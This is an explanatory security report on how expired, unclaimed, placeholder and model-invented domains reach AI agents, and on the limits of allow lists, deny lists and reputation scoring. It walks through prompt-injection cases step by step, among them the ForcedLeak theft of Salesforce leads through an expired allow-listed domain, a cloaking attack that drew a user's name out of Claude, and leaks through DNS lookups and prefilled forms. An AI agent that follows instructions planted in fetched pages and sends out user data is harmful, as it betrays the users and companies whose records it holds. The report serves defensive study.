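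Like So and colleagues' experiment with 201 lapsed names, the study measured an opportunity for attack. LinkTel is its only example of an actual attack, and the figures describe one region in July 2014. The count could be too high, because the researchers assumed that the address for change notices, which they could see in a public copy of the database, shared a domain with the network's technical contact. It could also be too low, because their strict grouping excluded networks with several contact domains and they ignored any network that an attacker might already have been using.

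### Buying a respectable history

A fourth group of buyers pays for a domain's good reputation. Infoblox's main example is Sable Squirrel, which runs pirate football streams, mostly in Vietnamese, and steers viewers to gambling sites. According to Infoblox's *$7 Million in Expired Domains Fuel a Streaming Empire* (2026), it controls more than 10,000 domains. Many are new registrations that advertise its streaming brands. It bought others at auction after their owners let them expire, including a cybersecurity company's domain, the site for a planned merger of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons, and General Electric's healthymagination.com.

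Infoblox extrapolated the $7 million from the prices it found for about 160 of the group's expired names, which totalled more than $430,000, or about $2,700 each. At that average price, $7 million would pay for about 2,600 expired names, roughly a quarter of the group's domains. The estimate may be too high if expensive auctions leave clearer records than cheap ones. Some summaries mistakenly treat all the group's domains as expired names. ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks*, for example, describes all 10,000 as expired names that the group bought for over $7 million.

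Among the domains for which Infoblox could trace both the purchase date and the date of first use, 24% went live on the day Sable Squirrel bought them and 94% within two weeks. In February and March 2026, Vietnamese authorities froze a streaming network's main sites and charged 30 people. Infoblox thinks the network and Sable Squirrel are very likely the same operation. Sable Squirrel's new registrations almost stopped for a month, but by April they exceeded their earlier level. The group made about 12% of its purchases in May, shortly before the football World Cup.

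In November 2025 the group also began to use some of its domains to control malware. Infected computers contacted these domains for instructions, while the same addresses showed football to human visitors. One of them, cel-robox.com, had belonged to a maker of 3D printers. Infoblox confirmed 405 domains used this way and found more than 31,000 malware samples that connected to the group's domains. Most of the samples were tools for stealing data or operating a computer remotely, and many had the names of the group's streaming and betting brands in their file details. Some carried the signature of a known ransomware program, but the ones Infoblox tested did not encrypt any files, and Infoblox does not claim that anyone suffered a ransomware attack.

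About 12% of the networks that use Infoblox's cloud security service looked up at least one of the control domains. The share with infections could be lower, because the same domains also served football fans and gamblers. Nearly 70% of the networks that did so looked up colatv88xb.cc, which the group also used to track betting traffic. Its name resembles the group's own brands more than any former business, so a reputation inherited from a former owner probably had little to do with its reach.

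Infoblox argues that Sable Squirrel buys old domains partly because many security tools treat age and history as signs of trustworthiness. Judging by the prices it pays, the group does seem to value history. But old domains also bring visitors and links from other websites, which a streaming business would pay for even if security tools ignored a domain's age. Infoblox also has a commercial interest in the claim that older methods fall short, because it sells a security service based on DNS data.

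In blocklist data from 2017, Miramirkhani and colleagues found that among re-registered domains that turned malicious, those with a clean past reached blocklists sooner than those with a malicious past. More than 60% of all the domains that turned malicious were on a blocklist within 80 days of re-registration. This is only weak evidence that a clean past does not delay blocklisting. The researchers did not know when the abuse began, so they counted from the day of re-registration, and the owners of previously clean domains may have started abusing them sooner.

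## How an expired domain reaches an automated agent

Agents get most of the domain names they contact from sources such as search engines, company documentation, add-ons the user installed, or the model's training text. Usually nobody checks who holds a domain now, even though its name was recorded earlier. An expired domain can also stay on the list of sites an agent is allowed to contact, as in the ForcedLeak attack on a Salesforce agent.

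### Search results

A search engine works from an index, a stored record of pages it visited earlier. An agent's search tool returns the pages that rank highest in that index, and the agent opens one or two of them, assuming that a high rank means a useful page. For an expired domain, that rank reflects links and relevance the site built up under its old owner. After the site closes, its pages can keep their rank until the search engine updates its index, and anyone who buys the domain before then gets that rank too.

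AIR Security, a company that researches attacks on agents, looked for such sites in its "Web Hole" study, published in October 2026. Its researchers compiled about 2,000 queries that an agent might send during ordinary work and checked roughly 6,500 sites. *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 36 of the sites still appeared in search results although their domains were unregistered and anyone could buy them.

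The 36 unregistered domains amount to about one site in 180. The chance that a given search returns one can differ from this, because it depends on how many sites each search returns and how often the same ones recur. The count also leaves out expired domains that somebody had already bought. An unregistered domain cannot harm an agent until someone registers it, so the 36 names measure the opportunity for attack, as So and colleagues' 201 names did.

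AIR's examples include pyquestions.com and thestackoverflow.com. A deleted .com name normally spends at least 35 days out of the DNS before its release, so the search engine was probably still listing pages that had been unreachable for at least that long. Thestackoverflow.com came up in a search about a feature of AngularJS, a toolkit for building websites. Its name resembles that of Stack Overflow, a popular question-and-answer site for programmers, so a buyer would benefit from both the resemblance and the old site's search rank.

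The Russian news site SecurityLab (2026) describes how a page on such a domain could reach Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), based on an inspection of Anthropic's coding agent while it ran, adds detail about the two tools involved. With pyquestions.com, the attack would go like this:

1. A user asks the agent to fix a Python program that stops with an error. The agent sends a query about the error to its search tool.
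2. The tool returns a small set of links and page titles, one of which is on pyquestions.com. The list does not show that the domain has lapsed or changed hands.
3. The agent passes the link to its fetch tool. If nobody owns the domain, the request fails and the agent can try another result. If an attacker has registered it, the attacker's server sends back a page.
4. A language model reads the page and writes a short answer to the question that the agent asked about it. The agent receives this answer instead of the page itself.
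5. The answer enters the agent's context. If it still contains the attacker's instructions, the agent may follow them as part of the repair.

The summary in step 4 may leave out the attacker's instructions because they are unrelated to the question. But an attacker can present them as the fix for the error, such as a command that installs a missing component, and a faithful summary would then include them. The summary also makes an attack harder to investigate. As Lagonsin points out, users may have little idea what the tool took from a page before the agent acted on it.

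AIR described two ways to get harmful content into search results. An attacker can build a useful site, wait for it to rank well and then change the content, or buy a defunct site that already ranks. AIR considers the second way easier. According to SecurityLab, AIR presented no evidence that criminals were using unregistered domains from search results to attack agents on a large scale.

In November 2026 AIR published a larger test, the WebSec Benchmark, which compared eight search services that developers connect to agents. To create the queries, according to *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds* (Faisal, 2026), AIR started with 8,684 recorded sessions in which open-source coding agents fixed real bugs in software on GitHub. It kept the 850 sessions that had relied most on search, and for each of them wrote 50 queries that a developer or agent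 might realistically send. The test used 4,719 queries, presumably selected from the resulting 42,500.

The services returned more than 282,000 results, and AIR counted 1,026 exposures to malicious or risky content. In 534 searches, the results included something already known to be malicious. If AIR sent every query to all eight services, that is about 1.4% of searches. The rate ranged from 0.8% for the safest service to 2.2% for the riskiest, so changing services would reduce the risk but not remove it. The queries were ordinary searches about errors, packages and software libraries, and none mentioned anything malicious.

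These figures do not measure how much expired domains contribute, because the 1,026 exposures cover six kinds of attack, including fake package pages, hidden instructions and re-registered domains, and Faisal gives no separate count for each. In the one real case Faisal describes in detail, attackers used the slower method of building a page to rank first in searches about cryptocurrency projects, and the page led to malware. The queries may also be unrepresentative, since they came from the sessions with the most searching. Outsiders cannot check this because AIR has not released its queries or its scanner.

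### Documentation and skills

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, a plain-text guide to their pages for language models. It is not an official standard, according to specification.website's *llms.txt*, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish one for their own developer documentation. An agent that finds installation instructions in such a file has good reason to think the company wrote them. But the instructions may name things the company does not control, such as a package in a public software library or an address on a hosting service. If one of those names is unclaimed, a stranger can claim it without tampering with the company's website.

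The security researcher Alon Hertz searched llms.txt files for names of packages and domains that nobody had registered. Starting with about 15,000 companies, Hertz found llms.txt files on 6,214 live domains, according to 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that files on 120 sites, or about 2% of those domains, contained such names. The Japanese article reports more than 237 unregistered names, which would be about two per site. The accounts differ on how many files Hertz read, giving 8,565 and 8,265, which looks like a typing error in one of them.

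Only some of these names had expired. According to TechRadar, a name might be free because somebody had renamed or abandoned a package, made a copying mistake, or published documentation containing a name that a language model had invented. Most of 三村's categories are packages, but the free names also included unused or lapsed addresses on hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify. These resemble the abandoned Azure address in Bachu's example, because the hosting company keeps its domain and only the customer's part of the address becomes available.

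Hertz then registered some of the unregistered package names and published a harmless program under each one that reported only that it had been installed. The first report from a company that Hertz identified as part of the Fortune 500 arrived within four minutes. A second such company followed within the hour, and TechRadar mentions "a few dozen more". These reports do not show whether an agent or an employee installed the package, but Hertz also tested agents directly, using five model configurations and two command-line programs. In some of those tests, the task gave only a vendor's name, and the agent found the documentation and installed the unregistered package without further prompting.

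At least one attacker had already taken such a name. Clerk, a company that provides login systems, published documentation that could lead agents to run a command with npx. This program looks for a package with that name on the computer and, if it finds none, can download one from npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. A stranger had registered the command's name on npm and uploaded code that sent details of the user's computer elsewhere. Clerk has since changed its documentation to name the correct package. The stranger registered the name before Clerk did, so this attack did not depend on anything expiring.

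The study therefore shows that agents will follow a trusted company's instructions to a name that a stranger controls. It is weaker evidence about expired domains, since all the installations Hertz measured involved packages. An instruction to download a program from an expired domain could be exploited in the same way, but an attacker would have to find one that agents follow.

Sources disagree about how often agents read these files. Lumar's *llms.txt* says that publishing one currently makes no difference to what agents do. It cites Ahrefs, a web traffic analysis company, which found that 97% of 137,000 such files never received a request from an AI company's crawler. Hertz's tests suggest an important exception. Most llms.txt files belong to sites that an agent would rarely need, but a coding agent setting up a particular product has a reason to open that vendor's file. Even by Ahrefs'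 figure, about 4,000 files did receive requests.

Site owners may not notice when a file becomes dangerous. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) examined 736 hosting and infrastructure companies and found that 110 had an llms.txt file, but none of those 110 had a control to detect changes to it. Such a control would catch an intruder who edited the file, but not a stranger who registered a domain mentioned in it, because the file would stay the same. To catch that, the company would have to regularly check every outside domain in its documentation.

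Agents can also pick up domain names from skills, which are sets of instructions, sometimes with code, that users install to help an agent with a particular task. According to *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026), the company Manifold Security found that placeholder domains in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub were sending some visitors to scams. A placeholder is a made-up address that the reader of an example is supposed to replace. The internet's naming authorities reserve example.com and a few other names for this purpose, but many programmers use names that anyone can buy.

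Unlike an expired domain, a placeholder domain can belong to a stranger from the start, whether or not the name ever lapsed, because the person who writes it into a skill assumes that nobody owns it. In both cases, the text stays the same while someone else decides what the address returns. Copies of a skill can also spread quickly. According to PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, 16 users downloaded and ran a deliberately poisoned skill in the first eight hours after a researcher published it on ClawdHub, a site for sharing skills.

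### Training data and invented names

Expired domains were a concern for AI developers before agents were common. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues described what PromptRiskDB calls a split-view attack. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and developers download the pictures from those addresses when they train a model. The people who compiled the list may have checked the original pictures, but a developer who uses the list a year later gets whatever the addresses now return. The researchers found that some domains on such lists had expired and that anyone could buy them. A buyer could have replaced the pictures with others chosen to change how the model behaved.

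A model can also produce an address from its training instead of searching for it. The address may be out of date or invented. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls an invented name a "phantom domain" if an attacker has registered it or could do so. Its researchers asked models about many brands and collected 2.1 million different web addresses. Forkast reports that 809,455 of them did not exist, and that these came from about 250,000 domains. Another 13,229 addresses, or about 0.6%, were already malicious.

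Attackers can predict some of the domain names that language models invent, because different models often invent the same ones. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) describes two cases of attackers registering such domains, one resembling a national postal service's and the other a bank's.

The internet security company Netcraft ran a smaller test, asking a model where to log in to 50 brands. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the model gave 131 hostnames, 34% of which did not belong to the brand. Nearly 30% were unregistered, parked or inactive. Netcraft describes all of these as open to takeover, which overstates the risk for parked names because they already have an owner. The group may also include both invented names and real ones that had expired, since the two can look the same to someone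 who tries them today.

| Kind of name | Did someone else hold it before? | Why an agent might use it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain | Yes | A search index or document still refers to it | pyquestions.com |
| Phantom domain | Usually not | A model invented it | A false address for a bank |
| Placeholder domain | Not necessarily | An example in a skill contains it | The domains that Manifold found |
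| Unclaimed package name | Sometimes | A company's documentation mentions it | The npm package in the Clerk case |

An expired domain may still offer an attacker links, visitors and a place in search results, while a phantom domain offers only the model's tendency to produce it. A phantom domain is also newly registered, so a filter that flags recent registrations may catch it. An expired domain sold before deletion keeps its old creation date and would pass the same filter.

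### How agents differ from human visitors

Someone who used to read a site may notice that it has a new design or that it now offers betting tips instead of programming advice. An agent usually starts a task with no record of earlier visits, so it has nothing to compare the page with. A person who finds the site for the first time through a search has nothing to compare it with either, but may still hesitate at a strange layout or bad writing. An agent that receives only a summary of the page doesn't see the layout or the original text.

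People checking an agent's work may not see the same page the agent saw. A program that fetches a page normally sends the server a short label identifying itself, and the server can use this label to choose what to send back. In the Web Hole study, AIR found sites that showed one page to agents and another to ordinary browsers. For the WebSec Benchmark, it therefore fetched every result twice, once as an agent and once as a browser. Attackers can also hide instructions outside the visible text. SecurityLab mentions an earlier test that placed them in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page.

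Willison (2026) describes a test attack that used cloaking against Claude, showing a page only to visitors whose user-agent string included "Claude-User". The page claimed that a security system protected the site and that AI assistants could identify themselves by giving their user's name. To do so, the assistant had to follow links to the user's profile, one for each letter of the name. Each link it opened sent a request to the attackers' server, so the sequence of requests spelled out the name. The attackers also obtained the user's home city and employer.

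The attack required only that the assistant could fetch pages, not that it had permission to send email or run commands. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and has since stopped the fetch tool from following links on pages it has fetched. The test did not use an expired domain, but a re-registered one would suit such an attack because an agent might open it during an ordinary search.

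Agents also work faster than people. A person who copies a command from a website may read it first, ask a colleague or wait until the next day. An agent may run the command immediately, and a company may have many agents doing so at once. A warning that arrives an hour after the domain changes hands may therefore come too late. Speed matters less if the agent must ask for approval before each risky step and the approver reads each request.

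As with any injection, the harm depends on the agent's tools. Willison's example shows that a tool meant for reading can also send information out, so a developer assessing what an agent could leak has to consider every tool that contacts an outside server, including those that seem only to fetch data.

### How common planted instructions are

Few llms.txt files contain malicious instructions. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* examined 584,107 of these files from one of the nonprofit's regular web surveys in 2026. An automated search flagged ten that seemed to tell a model to disregard its instructions. Researchers read all ten and judged four to be genuine: a security researcher's labelled test, two protests, and a training policy that told the reader to ignore its instructions and fetch another address. In all four, the author had added the text deliberately, and none looked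 like the work of an intruder.

The search of Common Crawl was designed to avoid false alarms, and the number of attacks it missed is unknown. An attacker can write "install this package to fix the error" without telling the model to ignore anything, so a search for suspicious phrases could miss the most plausible attacks. The files also came from a single crawl, and a server that shows its instructions only to agents could have sent the crawler harmless content.

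Text that tries to influence models in milder ways is more common. The same search found 3,793 files containing instructions meant to steer a model's behaviour, such as which pages to prefer, and 102 containing instructions to promote something. Another 14,812 files, or 2.5%, advertised the domain for sale. Almost all of these came from GoDaddy's parking service, which generates them from a template. Common Crawl did not check how many of the domains had expired, but the files show that a parked domain can already serve text written for agents.

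AIR's figure of about 1.4% of searches is far higher than four files in more than half a million, but the two studies counted different things. AIR included malware and fake packages as well as planted instructions, and it examined a search service's results for programming questions. Attackers have a reason to target those results because coding agents can often install software. The Common Crawl study looked mainly at a random sample of websites, most of which would not interest an attacker. Neither figure gives the share of re-registered domains that contain instructions for agents.

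Once a bad page reaches an agent, the result depends heavily on the model and the program around it. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested 15 models in three kinds of search agent by giving them unreliable websites. The highest rate of unsafe results for any combination of model and agent was 90.5%, with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now old. Reminding the models to be careful with what they read made little difference.

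## Manual allow lists and deny lists

Because warnings to the model help so little, many developers also restrict which domains an agent can contact. With an allow list, the software refuses requests to any domain not on the list, while with a deny list it refuses only requests to listed domains. An expired domain gets past an allow list if someone added it while the old owner still held it, and it gets past a deny list until somebody reports the new owner.

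### Where the lists sit

A coding agent's commands often run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, programs in the sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay that runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy checks each requested domain against the permitted domains and asks the user about new ones. According to Anthropic, these checks also apply to any program that the agent's commands start, so a command planted by an attacker cannot avoid them by launching a second program.

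The agent's fetch tool can have its own list. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes an allow list and a deny list for the domains Claude fetches from, but a developer cannot use both together. An entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com. The tool runs on Anthropic's servers, so a sandbox on the developer's computer cannot control what it fetches.

A list can also apply in the browser of the person who reads the agent's answer. Many websites send a content security policy with each page, which lists the sources from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. This matters for agents because a web address can carry data. If an answer includes an image at attacker.example/c.png?n=secret, the browser requests that address, which sends the word "secret" to the attacker's server even if no image comes back. The browser makes this request after the agent has finished,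 so limits on the agent's network access would not stop it.

### The case for a short list

A proxy that enforces a list treats a given domain the same way every time, and text on a web page cannot change the result. If an injection succeeds but the agent cannot reach the attacker's server, the theft will probably fail. For this reason, PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) calls the allow list the primary defence against agents leaking data over the web. PromptArmor sells assessments of AI products, but its reasoning holds for any attack that depends on an unlisted domain.

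An allow list also blocks domains that nobody has yet identified as dangerous. None of the 36 unregistered domains that AIR found in search results could harm an agent that can contact only python.org and its operator's website. The same list would block most lookalike names and names that a model invented.

Lists are also easy to inspect. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, offers a "Balanced" policy that permits common services such as package libraries by default, and a "Locked Down" policy that permits only what the user explicitly allows. Docker's *Policies* describes a log of the hosts each sandbox has contacted, including blocked requests. An administrator can compare the log with the list and delete entries that no agent uses.

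Asking the user to approve every request tends to wear people down. Anthropic warns that users who repeatedly click "approve" may pay less attention to what they are approving. A list covers routine cases in advance, so users have fewer requests to review.

These advantages are greatest when a task needs few sites. An agent that files expense claims may need only three, which someone can check by hand. Nobody can write such a short list for an agent that answers open-ended research questions, so its developer has to permit either a very large number of sites or every site except known bad ones.

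### ForcedLeak

In September 2025 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, showed how an expired domain could defeat an allow list. The attack targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Noma named it ForcedLeak, and The Hacker News (2025) reports its severity score as 9.4 out of 10.

Many companies that use Salesforce publish a Web-to-Lead form, which visitors to a website or a trade-show stand can fill in to ask about a product. Salesforce stores the answers directly among the company's sales leads. Noma's own report, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a security forum as *ForcedLeak*, describes how the researchers built an attack on top of this form:

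1. They asked an Agentforce agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "orange", so it would deal with requests that had nothing to do with sales.
2. They looked for a form field with room for instructions. The name, company and email fields hold 40 or 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000.
3. In the description they wrote four requests. The agent was to count the leads, answer the colour question, list the leads' email addresses, and end its reply with an image whose web address contained that list.
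4. Playing an employee, they asked the agent to check the new lead, answer its questions and draft an email with the results. The agent followed the planted requests along with the employee's.
5. When the reply appeared on screen, the request for the image carried the email addresses to the researchers' server.

Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the last step, because it allowed images only from about 20 named domains and their subdomains. But Salesforce had let one of those domains, my-salesforce-cms.com, expire. The researchers bought it for $5 and pointed it to their server.

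Noma argues that the theft would have been impossible without a way around the policy, which it found in the expired domain. There was probably at least one other way, because the policy also permitted images from any address ending in amazonaws.com, where anyone with an Amazon cloud account can set up a service and record the requests it receives. The expired domain had the advantage of looking like Salesforce's own. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* says such an attack could well have gone unnoticed because it used a trusted domain. Noma demonstrated the method but did not report that criminals had used it.

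### What Salesforce repaired

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it on 31 July. According to Willison (2025), Salesforce audited and corrected its content security policy, then restricted the addresses that agents could put in their answers. It also regained control of the expired domain. The restriction on agents took effect on 8 September, six weeks after Noma's report, and Noma published its findings on 25 September.

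The restriction relies on Trusted URLs, an existing Salesforce feature in which each customer's administrator lists the outside addresses the company needs. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that Agentforce now removes any unlisted address from a reply before the browser displays it, so the browser never requests an image from an unlisted domain.

The repair did not stop agents from following planted instructions. Salesforce described the list as a safeguard for use "after a successful prompt injection". The repair also created many new lists to maintain, since every customer now keeps one and any listed domain can expire. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* points out that an entry applies throughout the customer's Salesforce system, not just to its agents, so one stale entry can expose more than the agent it was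 meant for.

A customer also cannot audit every allowed address by reading its own list. An older edition of Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs* explains that the company adds addresses of its own to the content security policy and updates them regularly. The expired domain was presumably one of these, in which case no customer could have removed it.

Later attacks avoided the list. In a demonstration called PipeLeak, Capsule Security planted instructions in the same kind of form, and the agent emailed out customer data, according to longform.social. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* notes that email bypassed Trusted URLs on customer-built agents. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) records that Salesforce patched this flaw too.

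In June 2026, Zenity Labs reported a way to leak data through DNS lookups. The stolen text forms part of a domain name, so looking up acme-50000.attacker.example sends "acme-50000" to the attacker's DNS server even if no page loads. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the technique worked despite the removal of untrusted addresses until Salesforce fixed the flaw on 18 August. Neither attack needed an expired domain. Nine months after the ForcedLeak repair, attackers could still use a public form to give instructions to an agent with access to customer records.

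Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 the company also began requiring a person's confirmation before agents took certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. This would not have prevented ForcedLeak, in which the agent only read records and wrote a reply.

### How quickly a list goes stale

A list can be correct on the day someone writes it and wrong a year later. Suppose that it contains n domains, and that each has the same chance p of lapsing within a year, whatever happens to the others. The chance that one particular domain does not lapse is 1 − p. The chance that none of them lapses is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one lapse is:

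1 − (1 − p)^n

For a list of 200 domains, each with a 0.5% chance of lapsing in a year, this is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Both inputs are illustrative assumptions, and the table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Domains on the list | If p is 0.1% | If p is 0.5% | If p is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 22% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 98% |

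Salesforce's image policy had 20 domains, so at the middle rate about one in ten lists of that size would have a domain lapse each year. If nobody reviews the 200-domain list, the chance of at least one lapse rises from 63% after one year to about 87% after two.

Lapse rates vary between domains. Suppose that 190 of the 200 belong to large, careful companies and never lapse, while the other ten belong to small projects and have a 10% chance each. The average is still 0.5%, and the chance of at least one lapse is 65%, almost the same as before. But an administrator who knows which ten could lapse only has to watch those.

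Lapses are also somewhat correlated. If one company holds eight of the domains and forgets to pay its registrar, all eight may lapse together. This makes years with no lapses and years with several both more likely than under the formula, so 63% would be somewhat too high.

A lapse also doesn't always lead to an attack, because the owner may renew in time and many expired names have no buyer. If one in five lapsed names got a new holder, as in Lauinger and colleagues' 2016 study of .com names, there would be about an 18% chance each year that at least one of the 200 domains would lapse and get a new holder.

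That could still be too low, since attackers look for names that others trust. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Its entry on acquiring domains covers buying expired names, and notes that defenders may already have put them on allow lists or trust them because of their history.

Attackers can often read the list too. A website must send its content security policy to the browser, so anyone who can open the page can see which domains it permits and check whether any are for sale. Noma found my-salesforce-cms.com by reading Salesforce's policy, and Salesforce could have found it the same way. Automated expiry checks would make this routine, but they would miss a domain that was sold privately, as polyfill.io was.

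Old entries also tend to stay because deleting one might break something, while keeping it does no visible harm. PromptArmor advises administrators to ask who controls a domain before they add it, and warns against personal websites whose owners have no long record of being reputable. The advice is sensible for a new entry, but an expired domain may have an excellent record that a previous holder earned, so the administrator would have to ask again every time the holder could have changed.

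### Matching errors and wildcards

Even an up-to-date list fails if the software compares names incorrectly. Claude Code kept a list of trusted sites, including docs.python.org and modelcontextprotocol.io, that it could fetch from without asking the user. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24052*, an entry in the public register of software flaws, records that versions before 1.0.111 checked only whether an address started with a trusted name. An attacker who owned example.com could create modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com, and Claude Code would fetch from it without asking.

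The check matched names from the left, but control of a domain runs from right to left. Whoever holds example.com can create any name that ends in .example.com. A correct check accepts only the listed name itself or a name that ends with a dot followed by the listed name. Without the dot, an entry for python.org would also allow notpython.org, which a stranger could own.

An error can also make a list far wider than its author intended. The sandbox software behind Claude Code had a separate flaw, CVE-2025-66479, in which an empty allow list let the agent contact any server when, according to the documentation, it should have blocked everything. An administrator can catch this kind of fault by trying to reach a forbidden address after each change, which takes less than a minute.

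Many lists use wildcards such as \*.example.com, which covers every name under example.com. Wildcards are convenient when a company often adds servers, but they rely on one party controlling all those names. Salesforce's policy contained \*.my-salesforce-cms.com, so the browser accepted "cdn", a subdomain the researchers had made up. Listing one exact subdomain would not have protected Salesforce, though, because the buyer of an expired domain can recreate any of its old subdomains.

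A wildcard is riskier still when the domain belongs to a hosting company. PromptArmor gives \*.amazonaws.com as an example, because any Amazon customer can obtain a matching address without a domain having to expire. PromptArmor advises listing the exact address that the agent needs, such as one customer's storage area. This leaves fewer addresses for an attacker to use, but someone else can still claim an exact address if its owner gives it up, as with the abandoned Azure site in Bachu's example.

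### Permitted sites that host anyone's content

Some of the sites that agents need most let anyone publish. A coding agent that cannot reach GitHub or npm may be unable to do its job, so developers usually permit both. An attacker can then plant instructions in a GitHub project that direct the agent to upload private files to a public project or hide them in a new npm package. In each case the agent contacts only permitted domains.

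Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses docs.google.com as its example of an address to trust, so that the agent can work with a company's documents. That domain also hosts Google Forms. PromptArmor points out that a link to a form can contain answers already filled in, so an attacker could create a form and have the agent open a link with stolen data in the answers. For a company that keeps its documents with Google, removing docs.google.com from the allow list may be more disruptive than the risk justifies.

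Docker warns that its network filter restricts domains but does not inspect the traffic it allows. It also mentions domain fronting, in which the part of a request visible to the filter names a permitted domain but the encrypted part names another site. This works only if both sites use the same content delivery network and that network allows it.

Administrators can narrow some entries. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts a path as well as a domain, so a developer could permit one organisation's pages on GitHub instead of the whole site. This helps when the agent reads pages, but less when it uses services that accept uploads, because an attacker can supply the access key to their own account. The agent would then send data to the service's usual address, and only the key would show whose account received it. Rules based on where a link came from can catch some of these cases, which a domain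 list cannot distinguish from legitimate use.

### Why deny lists are late

A deny list suits agents that need the open web, because it leaves nearly everything available. It can also prevent a good deal of harm. In AIR's test of search services, 534 searches returned something already known to be malicious, and a deny list that included those results could have removed them before an agent opened them.

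The weakness of a deny list is the delay between the start of an attack and the domain being added. A person or a scanner first has to detect the harmful content. The list's maintainers then check the report and publish an update, which each program with its own copy has to download. An agent may finish its task long before any of this begins.

Cloaking slows the process further, because a list keeper who checks a complaint about a domain like Stuffy Squirrel's may see only harmless content.

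Caution further delays adding a once-good domain to a deny list. Blocking a week-old domain inconveniences almost nobody, but wrongly blocking one that thousands of websites load can break all of them. There may also be nothing to report for months after a sale. The known redirects from polyfill.io came about four months after its sale, so a deny list that required evidence of harm would have omitted the domain for most of that time.

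In Miramirkhani and colleagues' data from 2017, up to 40% of the domains that turned malicious were still not on a blocklist 80 days after re-registration. Sable Squirrel put most of the purchases that Infoblox could date into use within two weeks. However, the available data do not show that a domain's clean history delays its blocklisting once abuse has begun.

The same delay does more damage with an expired domain than with a new one, because an expired domain can receive requests as soon as someone buys it.

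Some attacks work without a malicious page that list maintainers could find. In ForcedLeak, my-salesforce-cms.com only had to receive requests for an image, so a scanner that visited it could have found an empty site with a history as a Salesforce domain.

Deny lists also go out of date, because a blocked domain can lapse and pass to a new owner. If the list's maintainer removes a criminal's domain after it lapses, a group like Shady Squirrel may buy it and use it unblocked. If the entry stays, an honest buyer inherits the block, as the makers of *Unstoppable* did on Facebook. In the 2017 data, keeping every old entry would have blocked the re-registered domains that were malicious again six months later, but also about four times as many that the scanners did not flag.

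## How domain reputation models score a name

A deny list can include a domain only after someone has found it to be harmful. A domain reputation model is meant to identify harmful domains sooner, by comparing each name with many others already known to be harmful or harmless. Expired domains are hard to score this way because much of what the model measures may describe the previous owner.

### From examples to a score

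Developers begin with labelled examples, usually malicious domains from blocklists and harmless ones from rankings of popular websites. For each domain they calculate features, which are measurable facts such as the age of the registration or the number of countries where its servers are. A program called a classifier then looks for combinations of features that separate the two groups. When it receives a new domain, it returns a score, often an estimate of the probability that the domain is malicious.

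| Kind of feature | Example | Why it may point to abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Registration data | Creation date, registrar | Criminals often buy many cheap names and use them soon |
| Lookup patterns | Number of lookups each hour | Interest in a scam may rise suddenly and then vanish |
| Hosting neighbours | Other domains on the same server | Criminals reuse servers because new names cost less |
| Links and popularity | Rank among visited sites | Few scams last long enough to become popular |
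| Wording of the name | Share of digits | Malware that generates names often produces random strings |
| Page content | Text or a screenshot | The page may imitate a bank's login form |

The model also needs a threshold, the score at which the software blocks a domain. A stricter threshold catches more malicious domains but also blocks more harmless ones. Researchers therefore report a detection rate, the share of malicious domains that the model flags, and a false positive rate, the share of harmless domains that it flags. The share of flagged domains that are malicious depends on both rates and on how common malicious domains are.

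### Notos

Notos, which Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues presented in *Building a Dynamic Reputation System for DNS* in 2010, was one of the first systems to score domains in general instead of looking for one type of attack. It used passive DNS data from an American internet provider with 1.4 million users, and from a shared collection covering other networks. It calculated 41 features:

- Eighteen described the addresses that a domain and its subdomains had pointed to, including how many networks and countries they were in.
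- Seventeen described the other domains on those networks, including the length of their names and how often each letter appeared.
- Six counted links to known abuse, such as malware samples that had contacted the domain.

To score a domain, Notos first estimated how closely its hosting resembled each of five patterns, such as that of a very popular site or a content delivery network. It then found the most similar group of domains in its records and checked which label was most common among the nearest ones. A final classifier combined these results with the six counts of known abuse. The score ran from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning the domain was probably malicious.

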